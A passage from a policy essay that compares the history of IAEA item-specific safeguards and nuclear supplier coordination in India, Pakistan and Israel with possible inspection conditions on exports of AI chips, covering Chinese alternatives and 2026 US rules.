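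Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That year it also started a plutonium reactor at Khushab in Punjab, and it later built three more there. The IAEA has never inspected Kahuta or Khushab.

Civil supply resumed with China, which sold Pakistan a 300-megawatt reactor for Chashma. The IAEA and Pakistan signed a safeguards agreement for it in 1993. China has since built three more units of similar size at Chashma and two much larger ones at Karachi, under agreements of 2007, 2011 and 2017. The Karachi reactor that Canada supplied closed in 2021. For three decades, Pakistan has added both inspected and uninspected plants, and its ten safeguards agreements place no limit on the uninspected ones.

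### Israel's inspected reactor at Soreq

The United States gave Israel a small research reactor in the 1950s under the Atoms for Peace programme. The reactor, at Soreq on the Mediterranean coast, started up in June 1960 and used American fuel. American officials had the right to inspect it until the IAEA took over in the mid-1960s. The IAEA now works there under a single agreement dating from April 1975.

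Soreq is the part of Israel's nuclear programme that Israel could most easily open to inspection. It makes very little plutonium and holds a modest amount of highly enriched fuel, which is the main material to guard. Israel has never bought a nuclear power station, whereas most of the inspected plants in India and Pakistan came from such purchases. President Nixon offered Israel and Egypt power reactors in 1974, but no sale to Israel followed.

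### Dimona and the American visits

Under a secret 1957 arrangement, France helped Israel build a heavy-water reactor near Dimona in the Negev desert and an underground plant for separating plutonium. Running at its listed power of 26 megawatts for 300 days a year, the reactor would make about 7 kilograms of plutonium, nearly enough for one bomb. Many analysts believe that Israel later ran it at higher power.

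The French government reconsidered in 1960 and asked Israel to accept foreign inspection. Israel refused. Under a compromise, French companies would finish the work already under contract, the French state would withdraw, and Israel would promise publicly that the reactor was for peaceful purposes. By the time France asked for inspection, it had delivered most of what Israel needed and had little left to withhold. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing has the same problem with chips that operators have already installed, though those operators will probably want new chips sooner than Israel needed a new reactor.

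American intelligence identified the site late in 1960, and in December Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that the reactor was for research. President Kennedy pressed Israel to let American scientists see it. They visited eight times between 1961 and 1969 under political understandings, and Israel had no legal duty to admit them.

The American visits to Dimona were much more limited than IAEA inspections. Israel chose the date and route, and the scientists usually had about a day to see a large complex. They left no cameras or seals between visits and could not take the measurements needed to account for nuclear material. Each team reported finding no direct evidence of weapons work, but the last, in July 1969, complained that the restrictions prevented it from guaranteeing there was none. The United States stopped asking to visit after President Nixon met Prime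 Minister Golda Meir that September.

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the underground plutonium plant to the *Sunday Times* in London. The American teams had walked through the site without finding the plant. Israeli staff had reportedly used false walls to hide the lifts that led down to it.

End-use checks on exported chips could turn out like the Dimona visits if the host government decides when officials visit and where they go. A single guided tour could confirm that a data centre exists and has the expected number of racks, but would reveal little about another hall the guide skipped.

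### Norway's heavy water

In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water, which the Dimona reactor needed. Unlike France, Norway insisted on a right to inspect. Israel promised to use the water only for peaceful purposes and to let Norwegian officials confirm this.

Norway used its right to inspect the water once, in 1961, while the water was still in storage and the reactor was unfinished, so the inspection could not show anything about later use. When the sale became controversial in Norway in the 1980s, the Norwegian government asked Israel for another inspection, and Israel declined. Under a 1990 settlement, Israel sold back about half of the water, and neither Norway nor the IAEA inspected the reactor.

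The United States had also supplied Israel with a much smaller quantity of heavy water, which the IAEA verified routinely. The two consignments differed in who was responsible for inspecting them. The IAEA had staff, a budget and a schedule, whereas the Norwegian foreign ministry would have had to start a diplomatic dispute each time it wanted to inspect. A chip supplier that kept an inspection right for itself might also find it awkward to use against a friendly government.

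Israel's neighbours have tried to bring Dimona under safeguards through the IAEA's annual conference of members. According to a background paper by the United Nations (2025), the conference asked in 1988 for a study of safeguards in the region, pending Israel's acceptance of safeguards on all its plants. The IAEA produced the study in 1989. In 1991 the conference made Middle East safeguards a separate agenda item for the first time, but Israel has still not accepted safeguards on all its plants.

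### What the IAEA covers now

At the end of 2023 the IAEA had 26 facilities in the three countries under item-specific safeguards. These were 18 power reactors, three research reactors, three fuel fabrication plants and two separate storage facilities. If each country's share had not changed since the end of 2022, India had 11 of the power reactors, all the fuel plants and both storage facilities, Pakistan had seven power reactors and two research reactors, and Israel had only the Soreq research reactor.

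The IAEA counts 11 power reactors in India, while India's separation plan lists 14. The IAEA counts by facility, and it probably treats some pairs of reactors as one.

The inspected plants hold a large amount of material.

| Material under item-specific safeguards, end of 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Plutonium in used fuel and reactor cores | 4,119 significant quantities, about 33 tonnes |
| Separated plutonium | 5 significant quantities, about 40 kilograms |
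| Highly enriched uranium | 2 significant quantities |
| Low-enriched uranium | 471 significant quantities |
| Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium | 1,726 significant quantities |
| Heavy water | 411 tonnes |

A significant quantity is the amount of nuclear material that the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb, after any further processing it needs. The 6,323 significant quantities in the table make up less than 3 per cent of all the nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Nearly two thirds of them are plutonium that nobody has separated from the fuel.

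As Hiroshima for Peace points out, the IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it carries out in these countries, so outsiders cannot tell how often inspectors visit a given reactor at Chashma or Rajasthan.

The IAEA repeated its usual conclusion about the safeguarded items for 2023 and 2025. *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an article on the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, names only India and Pakistan in its account of the 2025 conclusion. Israel was probably included too, because the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year, and 182 states with comprehensive agreements plus the five recognised nuclear-weapon states leaves three.

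### The twelve states of 1977

India, Pakistan and Israel are a small sample, and they are the countries that never gave up the right to build weapons. The earlier record looks different. In a 1977 issue of its Bulletin, the IAEA listed 12 states that had not joined the NPT but had some plants under safeguards, and reported that inspectors covered all significant nuclear activities in eight of them.

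The table compares the 1977 description with what later became public. The last column gives the date when a comprehensive agreement, or the state's accession to one, took effect, according to the IAEA's 2023 report.

| State | Uninspected plants known to the IAEA in 1977 | What became public later | Comprehensive safeguards in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | None | Enrichment plant, announced in 1983 | March 1994 |
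| Brazil | None | Enrichment with centrifuges, announced in 1987 | March 1994 |
| Chile | None | No uninspected plant | April 1995 |
| Colombia | None | No uninspected plant | December 1982 |
| Indonesia | None | No uninspected plant | July 1980 |
| Pakistan | None | Enrichment at Kahuta, reactors at Khushab, nuclear tests | Never |
| Portugal | None | No uninspected plant | June 1979 |
| Turkey | None | No uninspected plant | September 1981 |
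| India | Three reactors, two fuel plants, two reprocessing plants | Dhruva, more power reactors, further nuclear tests | Never |
| Israel | A large research reactor and a pilot reprocessing plant | Photographs of the plutonium plant | Never |
| South Africa | A pilot enrichment plant | Six nuclear weapons, since dismantled | September 1991 |
| Spain | A power reactor run jointly with France | No other uninspected plant | April 1989 |

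Nine of the twelve eventually accepted safeguards on everything, most of them within two decades. Item-specific inspection probably made the change easier, since the agency already knew many of the plants and the operators were used to keeping the accounts it required. But other causes seem to have mattered more. Spain and Portugal were entering the European Community, whose own nuclear inspectorate works jointly with the IAEA. Argentina and Brazil ended military rule, opened their secret plants to each other and then brought in the agency.

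Of the eight states with full coverage, five never built an uninspected plant that anyone has discovered. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan did, and Pakistan had already begun. The IAEA had said that it relied on the best information officially available to it, and Pakistan had no duty to report Kahuta. The agency's statement that all significant activities were covered described only the plants it knew about in August 1977, and could not rule out a secret project or predict what a government would build next.

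Only 12 plants outside the nuclear-weapon states lacked safeguards, counting a small research reactor in Egypt, while 550 had them. The IAEA thought it obvious that the 12 had produced or processed significant quantities of nuclear material, but it had no figures. India, Israel and South Africa owned ten of them, and all three countries used some of these plants to make weapons. Spain and Egypt owned the other two and did not use them for weapons. A state's uninspected plants were thus a better, though still imperfect, guide to its intentions than the plants it let inspectors see.

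South Africa had an American research reactor, SAFARI-1, which the IAEA inspected. After the United States stopped sending highly enriched fuel for it in the mid-1970s, South Africa made replacement fuel with uranium from its pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, which the IAEA could not inspect. The cut-off gave the plant a civil purpose, and from 1978 the plant also made the uranium for six bombs. The IAEA continued to inspect SAFARI-1 during this time.

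President F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled the bombs around 1990. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and its comprehensive agreement took effect two months later. De Klerk disclosed the weapons only in March 1993. IAEA staff compared the enrichment plant's production records with the uranium that remained and reported no sign that the declared stock was incomplete. This was possible because the government wanted to prove its case and had kept its records. Under the earlier item-specific agreements, IAEA staff could not have asked for the records.

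### Covered plants and weapons programmes

The IAEA has not published any finding that India, Pakistan or Israel diverted material from a plant under safeguards. The evidence is stronger for recent years, when the agency has published a conclusion annually, than for the 1970s and 1980s, when it kept most findings about individual states confidential. The Karachi reactor in the early 1980s is the main known case in which the agency doubted it could tell whether material had been diverted.

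Inspections also continued at Tarapur, Rajasthan and Karachi after the suppliers left, even though one would expect the buyers to retaliate by shutting inspectors out. India and Pakistan still wanted foreign fuel or reactors, and expelling inspectors would have deterred every possible seller. Inspections also did little to hinder their military work, since both countries had other plants for it.

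That last point makes it hard to credit inspection with preventing diversion. Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor on a promise of peaceful use and the Rajasthan power station under safeguards, and India made the plutonium for its first bomb in CIRUS. This fits the view that inspectors deter misuse, but India would probably have preferred CIRUS anyway. A small research reactor is easier to run for weapon-grade plutonium than a power station that has to supply electricity, and CIRUS was ready twelve years earlier. If India had had only Rajasthan, its government would have had to choose between the bomb and its standing with suppliers, but CIRUS spared it that choice.

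Safeguards did hinder the weapons programmes, because each state had to pay for separate military plants. India built Dhruva and Pakistan built Khushab while large amounts of plutonium accumulated in their inspected power reactors. For a poor country in the 1970s, a dedicated reactor or enrichment plant took years and a good share of its best engineers. Safeguards probably slowed the growth of these arsenals, though nobody can say by how much. A state with a large domestic chip industry could build separate military computing capacity far more easily than one that imports nearly all its computing power.

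## Whether suppliers hold together and buyers accept inspection

India kept IAEA inspectors at Tarapur in the 1980s because every government willing to sell it enriched uranium asked for them. India could have avoided inspection if a single seller had offered the same fuel without it. Nuclear exporters began discussing common terms in the 1960s, agreed on a strict rule only in 1992, and exempted India from it in 2008.

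### Early competition and the trigger list

In the 1950s each supplier set its own terms, and Canada asked for no inspections at CIRUS. When India later sought a power reactor, the United States called the main Western suppliers together for the first time. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based largely on British government archives, finds that these talks helped the suppliers understand the problem but produced no common controls. France insisted on deciding each sale case by case, so any terms the others agreed on would have sent orders to French companies.

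The NPT gave its members a legal minimum. Article III.2 forbids them to sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make or process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The treaty does not say which equipment this means. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle the question. Their list became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. As the Zangger Committee (2000) described them to an NPT conference, its conditions for sales to states outside the treaty were:

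- The buyer may not divert the supplied material, or material made in the supplied plant, to nuclear explosives.
- The buyer must accept IAEA safeguards on the supplied items and that material.
- The buyer may re-export the items to another state outside the treaty only if that state also accepts safeguards on them.

The committee's decisions on these item-specific terms did not legally bind its members, and each government put them into its own export law. The members also had to keep revising the list. They added detail on centrifuge equipment in 1984, when Pakistan's plant at Kahuta was already close to producing highly enriched uranium.

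### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

France had not joined the NPT and would not take part in a committee tied to it. After India's test in May 1974, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his staff planned a separate meeting of suppliers that France could attend. The United States invited Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union. The seven countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

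The seven governments quickly agreed on a list of goods and on most of their guidelines. A buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosions and to protect them physically, and a supplied enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's permission. The seven could not agree on whether a buyer had to put all its nuclear plants under safeguards, including those it had built itself. Stewart reports that in 1975 British officials counted four governments in favour and two more that would agree if France did. France regarded the NPT as discriminatory and refused.

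Britain suggested a compromise it called "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. The Americans doubted it would work. In 1978 fifteen governments published guidelines through the IAEA that required safeguards only on supplied items and whatever those items produced.

By then the group had stopped meeting. France worried that developing countries would think the suppliers were ganging up on them, and President Carter's officials had turned their attention to reprocessing. The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

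In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current and can drive centrifuges. Inverters have many ordinary industrial uses and were not on the list. Britain had no group to take the matter to, so it restricted its own exports and then, from late 1978, approached other governments one at a time. Stewart dates Pakistan's first working centrifuges to the same year.

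The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War brought the suppliers back together, and France was by then preparing to join the NPT. In Warsaw in April 1992, the 27 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) declared that they would require safeguards on all current and future nuclear activities before any significant new export to a state without nuclear weapons. The NPT counts India, Pakistan and Israel as states without nuclear weapons, regardless of what they have built. Members could still honour existing contracts and supply items essential for the safety of existing safeguarded plants. They also agreed to control exports of about 65 kinds of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, which closed much of the gap Pakistan had exploited.

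The 1995 NPT conference endorsed the same condition for new supply. A decade later, members of the Zangger Committee were still discussing the idea, according to a working paper published by the United Nations (2005).

### India's exemption and China's sales to Pakistan

The 1992 rule came under strain within two years. Stewart notes that in 1994 other members worried about Russia's plan to supply India with a nuclear power plant and enriched uranium. Russia treated the reactors as a commitment that predated the rule. In 2001 it also sent fuel to Tarapur under the safety exception, and nearly every other member objected.

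The United States then asked for a formal exemption for India to complete the deal that President Bush and Prime Minister Singh had announced in 2005. The group decides by consensus, so any one of its 45 members could have blocked the request. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others held out for stricter conditions. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, restated his country's voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests on 5 September 2008, and the group approved the exemption the next day. Members could now sell to India's inspected civil plants, although its other plants stayed closed to inspectors. The exemption did not require trade to end automatically if India tested again.

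China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and has sold Pakistan several reactors since. It argued that the third and fourth units at Chashma were existing commitments under an earlier agreement with Pakistan. The United States disagreed, but no member could overrule another. China later built two much larger reactors at Karachi. Pakistan thus got much the same treatment as India without a formal exemption.

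The two episodes weakened the 1992 rule but left item-specific inspection intact, since the IAEA inspects every power reactor that China has built in Pakistan. The NPT, which China joined in 1992, requires safeguards on such sales. Compliance has not been perfect, as a Chinese company sold magnets suited to centrifuges to the laboratory that ran Kahuta in the mid-1990s. Still, the treaty requirement has survived competition between suppliers better than the stricter 1992 rule, which was only a common policy.

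### Some inspection, or a reward for refusing

Supporters of selling to India argued that the choice was between partial inspection and none. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, backed the deal as a way to bring India closer to the non-proliferation system. India had gone without most foreign nuclear supplies for three decades and had built weapons anyway. Sixteen years after the 1992 rule, India, Pakistan and Israel still had not accepted comprehensive safeguards. The exemption put more Indian reactors under inspection, on terms that outlast any one supply contract.

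Opponents answered that the other members of the NPT had accepted inspection of everything, partly in return for access to nuclear technology. A state that could refuse inspection and still buy the same goods would lose little by refusing. Pakistan soon asked for the same treatment. In 2016 India and Pakistan both applied to join the NSG, and China insisted that new members belong to the NPT.

The opponents also argued that supplying the civil programme would help the military one. India was short of uranium in the years before the exemption, and its power reactors ran well below capacity. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam urged India in 2005 to class as many power reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and save its own uranium for weapons. A typical Indian heavy-water reactor of 220 megawatts burns about 30 tonnes of natural uranium a year. The same 30 tonnes could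 run the military reactor Dhruva for about 300 days, with the short exposure that suits weapons, and produce roughly 27 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs by the IAEA's measure.

This calculation also weakens the argument. Dhruva needs only about as much uranium as one power reactor, so India could probably have fuelled it without imports by generating slightly less electricity. Imports would matter much more if India built further military reactors or used its uninspected power reactors to make weapon plutonium. The imports therefore did more to remove a future limit on India's arsenal than a current one.

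The case for holding out is strongest for countries that are less determined to have weapons. The United States and Germany adopted the comprehensive condition before the group did, and Argentina and Brazil agreed to comprehensive safeguards in December 1991. The group's 1992 rule came too late to explain that decision, but their suppliers' policies may have contributed to it, along with the end of military rule.

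The opponents' argument about fairness has less force for AI chips at present, because no group of states has accepted general AI obligations in return for access to chips. Selling on narrow terms could still make a later treaty harder to negotiate if important buyers already had what they wanted. The uranium argument applies directly, because a state that buys chips for its hospitals and banks can move its domestically made ones to its army, even if it keeps every promise about the imports.

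### Who can withhold AI chips

Chip suppliers start from a stronger position than reactor suppliers did. Nvidia dominates the sale of AI chips and reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. AMD is its main direct competitor, while Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres. Nearly all of them depend on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need to print the finest patterns on a chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to hold data close to the processor.

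The governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could therefore impose a common condition on most of the world's supply. Japan is included because its companies supply other essential tools and materials. The United States can regulate much of the trade alone through its foreign direct product rule. It has also sought help, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some chipmaking equipment after talks with American officials. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group for controls on goods with military uses, is poorly suited to setting this condition because it makes decisions by consensus and Russia is a member.

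These governments coordinate mainly on what to withhold, above all from China. They have no counterpart to the trigger list, under which a buyer had to accept conditions to receive the goods. They also have commercial reasons to differ, as France did. ASML and the Korean memory makers have large Chinese sales to protect.

### What Chinese makers can supply

A buyer who dislikes American conditions would have to look to China, and Chinese makers cannot yet meet demand at home. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip for the year, according to a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Huawei's published specifications give an Ascend 950 series chip a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100, so the year's planned output would equal about 375,000 H100s in TPP.

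Memory is one of the main limits on Chinese AI chip production. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can make high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that American rules bar the three leading makers from selling it to China. Huawei designs its own but does not disclose who makes it. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, relayed a Reuters report that Chinese AI chip prices rose 20 to 50 per cent within two months, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT card rising to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000).

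Huawei is gaining ground nonetheless. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company estimates that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China. He also said, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, that Huawei had no plans for large-scale exports because it could not meet domestic demand, though a few countries in urgent need might receive limited quantities. The AI company DeepSeek has been training its next main model on Huawei chips, according to the Wall Street Journal report. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has moved the launch of a stronger chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year.

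Most buyers currently have no alternative to American chips, and nobody knows how long that will last. Mainland Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and this will probably limit their output for years. But Huawei could weaken the conditions without matching Nvidia, by offering a foreign government enough adequate chips without requiring inspections.

### China's response to American chips

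American terms for selling AI chips to China have changed repeatedly since 2025. In April of that year the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That summer it allowed the sales and asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200, which led to the conditions of January 2026 and a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

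The Chinese government proved as large an obstacle as the American one. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington relented on the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had security flaws or backdoors. It cited calls by American lawmakers for chips that report their location, the idea behind the Chip Security Act. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Congress had not passed the bill, but the prospect of location checks had already given Beijing a reason, or at least a public argument, for turning the chips away.

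Nvidia's data-centre sales to China were close to zero when the company reported its results in August 2026, then recovered briefly. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

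Many of the chips never reached Chinese data centres. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from the same month, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Their combined TPP is about 1.6 times that of Huawei's planned annual output of its latest chip. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. According to an earlier report, officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training only, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

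Chinese companies were keener than their government. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese firms also rented computing abroad. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could provide a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November 2026 rule on rentals "sets everyone back in China".

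In the nuclear cases, the buyer was usually the state or a body it controlled, so the same government weighed the need for fuel against intrusive inspections. With chips, a company may accept almost any terms while its government refuses. A condition agreed with ByteDance or Alibaba is no use to a supplier if Beijing blocks the chips or won't let anyone check them afterwards.

It is hard to tell how much of Beijing's refusal comes from fear of hidden controls and how much from the wish to build a domestic industry. The two motives support each other, since a government that wants independence has no reason to accept foreign checks on goods it hopes to replace. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a commission that advises Congress on China, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese leaders had already decided they could not depend on foreign technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that it is better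 to keep China reliant on American chips. If Kuiken is right, no wording of an inspection clause would persuade China to buy chips on a large scale under item-specific safeguards. It might still accept checks for a limited purchase, as India did for Tarapur.

China also rejected the rental rule. The Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised unspecified countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

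### Buyers with fewer alternatives

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and electricity but no chip industry, and in 2025 they accepted security and reporting conditions in return for Nvidia's best chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores licence requirements for several country groups, including one that contains both states, so they remain exposed to Washington's decisions. They are probably the buyers most likely to accept stronger inspection.

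Malaysia wants to remain a hub for data centres while avoiding American penalties, and its government has begun to collect information. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export or transship high-performance American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose the GPUs they import and the power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A national register of these disclosures would resemble the accounts states keep for the IAEA, and an outside inspector could check it. Malaysia has less reason to object to inspectors than a state that runs secret military projects on the same chips.

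India depends on imported AI chips, and its government subsidises access to tens of thousands of them for local companies and researchers. India is not among the countries newly subject to licences, so an ordinary Indian buyer currently faces few American conditions. If Washington asked for more, India would probably bargain as it did over reactors, choosing which data centres to open to inspection, asking for assured supplies and keeping its military computing outside the agreement. The United States wanted India as a partner against China in 2008, and it would probably have the same reason to settle for partial terms now.

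Suppliers can insist on inspection while chips are scarce, because other customers will replace any buyer who refuses. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would lose no revenue overall because other customers were waiting. If supply catches up with demand, sellers will have more to lose by insisting.

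### Proposals for a suppliers' arrangement

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* starts from the same concentration of supply. It proposes that the United States and the allies that control the chip supply chain regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and cooperate to keep states outside the arrangement from undermining it. The promise to share benefits is meant to answer the complaint, which France anticipated in 1977, that a suppliers' group is a cartel of rich countries.

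Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a different scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international body would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies, by checking that each state's AI regulation met agreed standards. Participating states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips to them. This resembles how aviation authorities audit one another's safety oversight.

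Both proposals resemble the 1992 rule more than INFCIRC/66 because they depend on how a state behaves in general. Suppliers could offer a narrower deal to states that refuse by adapting the Zangger Committee's three conditions. The buyer's government would promise not to use the supplied chips for forbidden purposes, let an outside inspector check them, and allow their re-export only to a buyer who accepted the same terms. American law already restricts re-export but has no equivalent of the first two conditions.

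Buyers could prefer an international inspector to the supplier's own for several reasons. INFCIRC/66 includes secrecy rules, a government can reject individual inspectors whom the IAEA proposes, and member governments have some say in how the agency works. The terms would also be harder for one side to change than American licence rules, which the US government has rewritten several times since January 2025.

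Supplier governments might benefit too, because a company that inspects its own customers has a conflict of interest, as Nvidia did when it counted the chips at Megaspeed. Huang, who had vouched for the count, resigned in November 2026, and the Wall Street Journal report linked his downfall to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

International inspectors would still face some suspicion. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Chinese or Indian officials would remember that and ask who had designed the inspectors' software. Suppliers would also have to pay for a new agency.

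The choice of founding members may matter more than the choice of inspector. The Soviet Union was one of the seven governments that began the NSG, despite Cold War rivalry, and Stewart lists it among those that wanted the group to keep meeting after 1977. Both superpowers feared new nuclear states more than they wanted the sales. China is the only likely source of chips sold without conditions, so an arrangement that excludes it would depend on Chinese makers remaining short of chips to export. The United States and China do not yet share a comparable fear about what third countries might do with AI chips, and much of American chip policy is aimed at China itself.

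## What partial inspection can show about a whole country

In its findings for 2024, the IAEA concluded that the material, facilities and other items to which it had applied safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities". For 75 other states, which have comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

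The narrower finding would not change if India made plutonium for bombs in the two reactors at Tarapur that it kept off its list.

The IAEA concludes only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" for states where it cannot yet rule out undeclared material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), read to the IAEA's Board, counts 63 such states in 2025 that had an Additional Protocol. Sada El-Balad reports another 32 that have comprehensive safeguards but no protocol.

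| States (2025) | What the IAEA concluded had stayed in peaceful use | What a reader can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with item-specific agreements | The items under safeguards | Inspectors found no sign of diversion or misuse of those items | Everything else in the country |
| 95 with comprehensive agreements, where the IAEA has not ruled out undeclared material | Declared material | Inspectors found no sign of diversion from what the state declared | Whether the state declared everything |
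| 75 with comprehensive agreements and a completed evaluation | All material | The IAEA also found no sign of undeclared material or activities | Anything hidden well enough to leave no sign |

### How the IAEA reaches a finding

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains these differences to member governments. For each state, a team of specialists reviews the state's own reports, inspection results, and other information such as satellite images, scientific papers and tips from other governments. The agency draws a conclusion only when it has finished the necessary checks, followed up on discrepancies and found nothing it considers a concern.

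Each finding therefore rests on a search that turned up nothing, and its value depends on where and how thoroughly the agency looked. Under the criteria it has used since the late 1980s, the agency aims for a 90, 50 or 20 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. It aims to detect a sudden diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of spent fuel within three months, and of natural or low-enriched uranium within a year. The agency says it can offer credible but not absolute assurance.

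The type of agreement determines where the IAEA looks. For a research reactor under an item-specific agreement, the agency works out how someone could misuse that reactor and plans checks to detect each method. An operator could remove fresh fuel, core fuel or spent fuel, or secretly put uranium targets in the reactor to make plutonium.

In a state with comprehensive safeguards, the agency works out how the state as a whole could acquire weapon material. For example, the state might take uranium from a declared conversion plant, shape it into targets in a hidden workshop, irradiate them in a declared reactor and extract the plutonium in a hidden laboratory. The agency plans checks for all four steps, including the two hidden ones. Under an item-specific agreement, it would look for misuse of the reactor but would have no duty to look for the workshop or the laboratory.

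The agency's staff may still know a good deal about plants they cannot visit, because they study satellite images and open sources for every state with an agreement. If an image suggests a hidden plant in a country with comprehensive safeguards, the agency can ask for an explanation and, if the answer is inadequate, make a special inspection. India and Pakistan have made no promise for the agency to verify at plants that aren't on the list.

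A clean finding about listed plants should therefore barely change an outsider's view of the rest of the country. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has a secret weapons project. A state with such a project would keep it away from the inspected plants, so it might pass inspection 99 times in 100. If a state without a project always passes, a clean finding lowers the outsider's estimate only to 49.7 per cent. If inspectors could instead search the whole country and would find a project half the time, a clean finding would lower the estimate to 33 per cent.

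### Imported fuel and home-mined uranium

An inspected import can help a weapons programme without anyone breaking a rule, as opponents of India's exemption argued. Inspectors would find all the foreign fuel where it should be, while the domestic uranium it replaced went into bombs.

*Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2006) estimated the size of this effect for India. It put the needs of India's uninspected reactors and weapons programme at about 475 tonnes of natural uranium a year, while the country's mines produced about 300. India had apparently covered the difference from old stocks. The paper calculated that if India imported fuel for the reactors it was about to open to inspection, it could run one uninspected power reactor partly with short fuel exposures and make up to 200 kilograms more weapon-grade plutonium a year. By the IAEA's measure of the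 plutonium needed for a first bomb, that is enough for about 25 bombs. To produce it, India would have had to refuel the reactor much faster and reprocess far more spent fuel.

Ashley Tellis, who had advised the American government on the deal with India, replied in *Atoms for War?* (2006). He argued that India had enough uranium in the ground for any arsenal it was likely to want, and that its shortage came from slow mining and milling, which it could fix itself. He also pointed out that India was making much less weapon-grade plutonium than it could.

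India's stock of weapon-grade plutonium has grown slowly since then. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated it at roughly half a tonne in 2006 and about 0.7 tonnes in the early 2020s. India therefore added about as much in some sixteen years as the physicists thought it could add in one year. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and India closed its CIRUS reactor during this period. India also holds several tonnes of uninspected plutonium separated from power-reactor fuel, which it has set aside for breeder reactors. This plutonium is less suitable for weapons, but a state could still use it to make them.

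The slow growth supports Tellis's view that uranium was not what limited India's arsenal. The physicists may be right about what India could do, because they estimated a capacity that India could still decide to use. The effect of substitution depends on whether the state was short of what it imported and whether it wanted more weapons.

### Imported chips and home-made ones

The same substitution can happen with chips. Suppose a state owns 100,000 domestically made chips, each about as powerful as an H100, with no outside monitoring. Banks, hospitals and online shops use 60,000 of them, which leaves 40,000 for a secret government project to train a large model. The state then buys enough foreign chips, which are subject to inspection, to take over all the civilian work.

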